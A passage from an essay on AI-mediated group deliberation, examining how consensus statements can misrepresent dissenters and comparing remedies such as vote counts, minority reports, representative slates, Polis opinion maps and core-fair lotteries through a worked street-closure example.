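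A second reply is that endorsement may express trust in a fair process, which some theorists of deliberation call "meta-consensus". Surveys after the 2024 sessions lend this some support. Participants mostly felt they had affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But the results pool all participants, so they could hide an unhappy minority. And if Martin endorsed the text because he trusted the process, the council could truthfully report that he accepted the outcome, but not that he supports the closure.

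The authors also describe agreement as "a prerequisite to act collectively". Palomo Hernández finds this paradoxical in a procedure that keeps its participants apart throughout. A simpler objection is that groups constantly act on majority decisions. The losing side needs to respect the decision, but nobody needs to write a statement saying that they agree with it.

The reply is much stronger when the parties have to sign the text itself, as with a treaty or a party platform. They cannot avoid having a single text, and the risk of misreading is smaller because everyone knows that the signatories to a treaty have made concessions. The machine's designers mention such negotiations as a possible, more speculative use.

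The designers answer the charge that the machine closes off debate by saying that they intend its statements as proposals for people to criticise, refine, and approve or reject, not as binding policy. The 2024 procedure only partly reflected this, because participants had to end by choosing one of two statements. A "neither" option would have let a group reject both.

### Adding a count or a minority report

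The easiest remedy is to publish how the group divided, because the experiments already collected the figures. The 2022 statement on smoking, for example, could have included a note that three of the four participants agreed with it and one somewhat disagreed.

A single count of how many people accept a statement can still mislead, because people may accept a text without supporting the policy in it. Two counts would solve this: "Four of us support closing the street and one opposes it. All five of us accept this statement as a fair account of our views." This wording shows that the group agrees on how to describe its disagreement, but it doesn't explain why one person opposes the closure.

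A minority report would record dissent separately, much as judges publish dissenting opinions beside a court's ruling. How well it protects dissenters depends on who writes it. If Martin writes it or has to approve it, the report can't misrepresent him. If a machine writes one report for several dissenters, the same problem recurs on a smaller scale, because two people who oppose the closure for different reasons must again share one agreed text.

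*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes to put the disagreement in the main text. Each candidate statement would have to represent the major clusters of opinion, include at least one minority critique and contain a "tension" line naming a conflict that the group has not resolved. Software would then choose the candidate with the highest value of

*a* × endorsement + *b* × coverage + *c* × diversity − *d* × erasure.

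Coverage measures how closely the statement's clauses match each cluster of opinions, and diversity does the same for minority clusters only. Erasure penalizes the statement for important critiques that no clause resembles. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree in advance on limits for the four weights, which determine how much approval the group gives up to include a minority.

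The proposal has no results yet, and its similarity measures could be a weak safeguard. For example, the sentence "We do not accept that deliveries are a reason to allow cars" uses much the same words as Martin's critique, so it might score well on diversity even though it rejects the whole critique.

Participants could also challenge a clause. In the proposal's worked example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which was their main point. One of the 12 challenges the clause and chooses a better version from several that the system offers. To make the group reconsider a whole statement, participants would need the support of a set share of the group, with 20 per cent as the suggested figure. That is 40 people in this example, so the 12 couldn't force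 a reconsideration on their own, although one dissenter could in a group of five.

The proposal describes a trial with about 750 participants that would cost only $11,000 to $15,000. It would compare the full system against human facilitators, ordinary machine mediation, and versions of the system that each lack one safeguard.

Recording dissent has drawbacks for the dissenter too. In a group of five, the others can easily guess who "one of us" is, which would matter to someone with as much to lose as the Korean juniors. A separate report could also weaken the minority's bargaining position. Once Martin has his own paragraph, his neighbours may see less need to give him an exemption in the main text, which he may care about more than the paragraph.

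### Giving each part of the group a statement

In a large consultation, the output could be a slate, a set of statements that represent different parts of the group. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Generative Social Choice*. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement represents *n*/*k* people, so in a slate of five for 100 residents, each represents 20.

Their fairness condition, balanced justified representation, assigns every resident to one statement on the slate, with 20 residents to each. Suppose 20 traders would all give at least a 6 to some statement that is not on the slate. The condition then requires that at least one of them be assigned to a statement they rate 6 or higher. The same holds for any other group of 20 or more and any other rating. This prevents a large minority with a shared view from being ignored completely, but the guarantee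 is weak, because the other 19 traders can all be assigned to statements they rate below 6.

The method builds the slate by finding the statement that best suits some set of 20 people, judged by the least satisfied of the 20. It assigns those people to the statement and repeats the search with the other 80. This applies maximin within a group of like-minded people, where a definite statement is much more likely to be chosen than it would be among all 100.

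A language model searches for the best statement, and Blair and Larson object that the method assumes the model finds it. In a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove guarantees that hold even when the model's answers are only approximately the best. They also let the organiser limit the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements.

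The size of the slate determines which minorities are guaranteed a statement. A group of 12 traders is guaranteed one on a slate of ten, where the threshold is 10 people, but not on a slate of five, where it is 20. In a group of five, Martin would be sure of a statement only on a slate of five, which is no shorter than the list of original opinions. A slate may also miss common ground, because a compromise that is everybody's second choice may not be the best statement for any set of 20.

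### Mapping the opinion groups

Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations, produces a map of opinion instead of a written consensus. Participants post short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike, then shows which comments divide the groups and which have support across them.

To find comments with support across groups, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together. In this invented example, the votes separate 80 residents from 20 traders:

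| Comment | Residents who agree | Traders who agree | Everyone who agrees | Product of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Add a loading bay | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.53 |

The closure has more support overall, but the loading bay has a much higher product, because low support in one group is enough to lower it. The product gives the traders as much weight as the residents, although there are only a quarter as many traders. The council can also see from the map that few traders support the closure, which a consensus statement about a loading bay would leave out.

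Polis has no guarantee like the one for slates. It groups people by their votes on all the comments, so if Martin agrees with his neighbours about benches, bus fares and litter, the software may group him with them, and his vote against the closure would then be counted as part of a small percentage in that group. Votes also don't include reasons, so the council would learn about the cement only if somebody posted a comment about it. Nobody turns the popular comments into a policy with conditions.

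### Drawing a statement by lot

Blair and Larson describe searches for a single text, but also a lottery that gives each possible statement a probability and then draws one. They want this lottery to be in the "ex-ante core", a fairness standard that applies before the draw.

Let *U*ᵢ(*p*) be the value that person *i* can expect, on average, from lottery *p*. In a group of *n* people, *p* is in the ex-ante core if there is no coalition *S* and no other lottery *p*′ for which

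(|*S*| / *n*) × *U*ᵢ(*p*′) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*)

for every member of the coalition, with a strict inequality for at least one. Here |*S*| is the number of members. The fraction is the coalition's proportional share of the probability. Two people out of five control 40 per cent, and the definition treats the other 60 per cent as worth nothing to them. They have a fair complaint if they could do better even on those terms.

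Suppose there are only two possible statements. "Close the street" is worth 1 to each of the four supporters and 0 to Martin, and "Keep it open" is worth 1 to Martin and 0 to the others. If the group publishes "Close the street", Martin gets 0. He could put his own 20 per cent of the probability on "Keep it open" and expect 0.2, so publishing "Close the street" for certain is outside the core.

If the group draws "Close the street" with 80 per cent probability and "Keep it open" with 20 per cent, each supporter expects 0.8 and Martin expects 0.2. The table shows the probability that various coalitions control and the probability they would need in order to give all their members what this lottery already gives them.

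| Coalition | Controls | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | 20% | 20% |
| One supporter | 20% | 80% |
| Martin and one supporter | 40% | 100% |
| Martin and three supporters | 80% | 100% |
| All four supporters | 80% | 80% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

No coalition controls more than it needs, so none has a surplus to make a member better off. The coalitions missing from the table all control less than they need.

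The Nash rule selects this lottery. If *q* is the probability of "Close the street", the product of the five expected values is *q*⁴(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0.8. The rule works in general because, if people switch from the lottery with the highest product to any other, the ratios of their new expected values to their old ones average at most 1 across the group. A coalition with a complaint would need a ratio of at least *n*/|*S*| for every member and more for one of them, so its members' ratios alone would add up to more than *n* and push the group's average above 1.

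If a good compromise is available, the group may not need to choose at random. Suppose a third statement, a closure with an exemption for deliveries, is worth 0.9 to each supporter and 0.7 to Martin. Publishing it for certain is in the core, because the four supporters could secure only 0.8 each with their share and Martin only 0.2 with his, and the argument about ratios rules out objections from mixed coalitions.

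But the core gives a lone dissenter little protection. The compromise would still be in the core if it were worth only 0.2 to Martin. In a group of 100, the core would guarantee him only a hundredth of what his favourite statement is worth to him, while 20 traders with identical views would be guaranteed a fifth.

One advantage of the core condition over maximin is that it compares each person's values only with that person's other values. If all of Martin's numbers doubled, the same lotteries would be in the core. The choice of zero still matters, because a coalition has to value the probability it gives up at zero.

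Blair and Larson tested the theory on artificial agents with random preferences. Each "statement" was a sequence of four abstract tokens with three options for each, which gave 81 possible sequences. For each method, the researchers calculated the largest factor by which any coalition could improve the result for all its members using only its own share. If the plain closure were worth 0.1 to Martin, for instance, he could raise this to 0.2 on his own, a factor of 2. The Nash lottery's factor stayed at 1 however polarised the agents were. When the sequence was chosen at random or by highest total value, some coalitions could do better. The test confirms the mathematics but didn't involve people or readable text.

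For real statements, a text's value to a person is the probability that their personal model gives to the whole text. This is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences per token compound. If one 45-token text averages 0.35 per token and another averages 0.30, the first is worth about a thousand times as much. A compromise would be worth almost nothing compared with each person's favourite, and the best lottery would come close to picking a person at random and publishing the text that suits them best. This is an inference from the formula, and it suggests that people's own ratings would be a better measure of value.

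The calculation also has to list every possible statement. Even with two options per token, there are more than a quadrillion possible 50-token statements. An operator could instead run the lottery over 16 finished drafts, but the guarantee would then hold only relative to those 16.

The larger problem comes after the draw. In the example with two statements, the group has a one-in-five chance of publishing a text that four of its five members reject. Otherwise, Martin gets the same result as under majority rule. Blair and Larson describe a lottery in the core as something that all parties have "implicitly agreed to", but they have implicitly accepted only the odds, and Martin may reject both the odds and the text. Unless the group also publishes the odds, readers will take the statement for a consensus.

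### When the council needs one text

A slate or a map leaves the choice of a single text to whoever acts on it. Officials given five statements can pick the one they already preferred and truthfully claim that some residents support it. If the residents vote on the slate instead, the majority can choose its favorite, although the minority's statement stays on the record. A lottery takes the choice away from both officials and voters, but whoever draws up the list of candidate statements still has a good deal of power. With a minority report, the majority has already settled the main text, and the council has to decide how much weight to give the dissent.

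Often, though, the council needs a single text only for the decision itself, which it can write in its own name: "The council will close the high street to cars, with an exemption for heavy deliveries. Of the five residents we consulted, four supported a closure and one opposed it because his customers cannot carry cement to a bus stop." Officials can act on this as easily as on a consensus statement, and it does not present Martin as agreeing to the closure.
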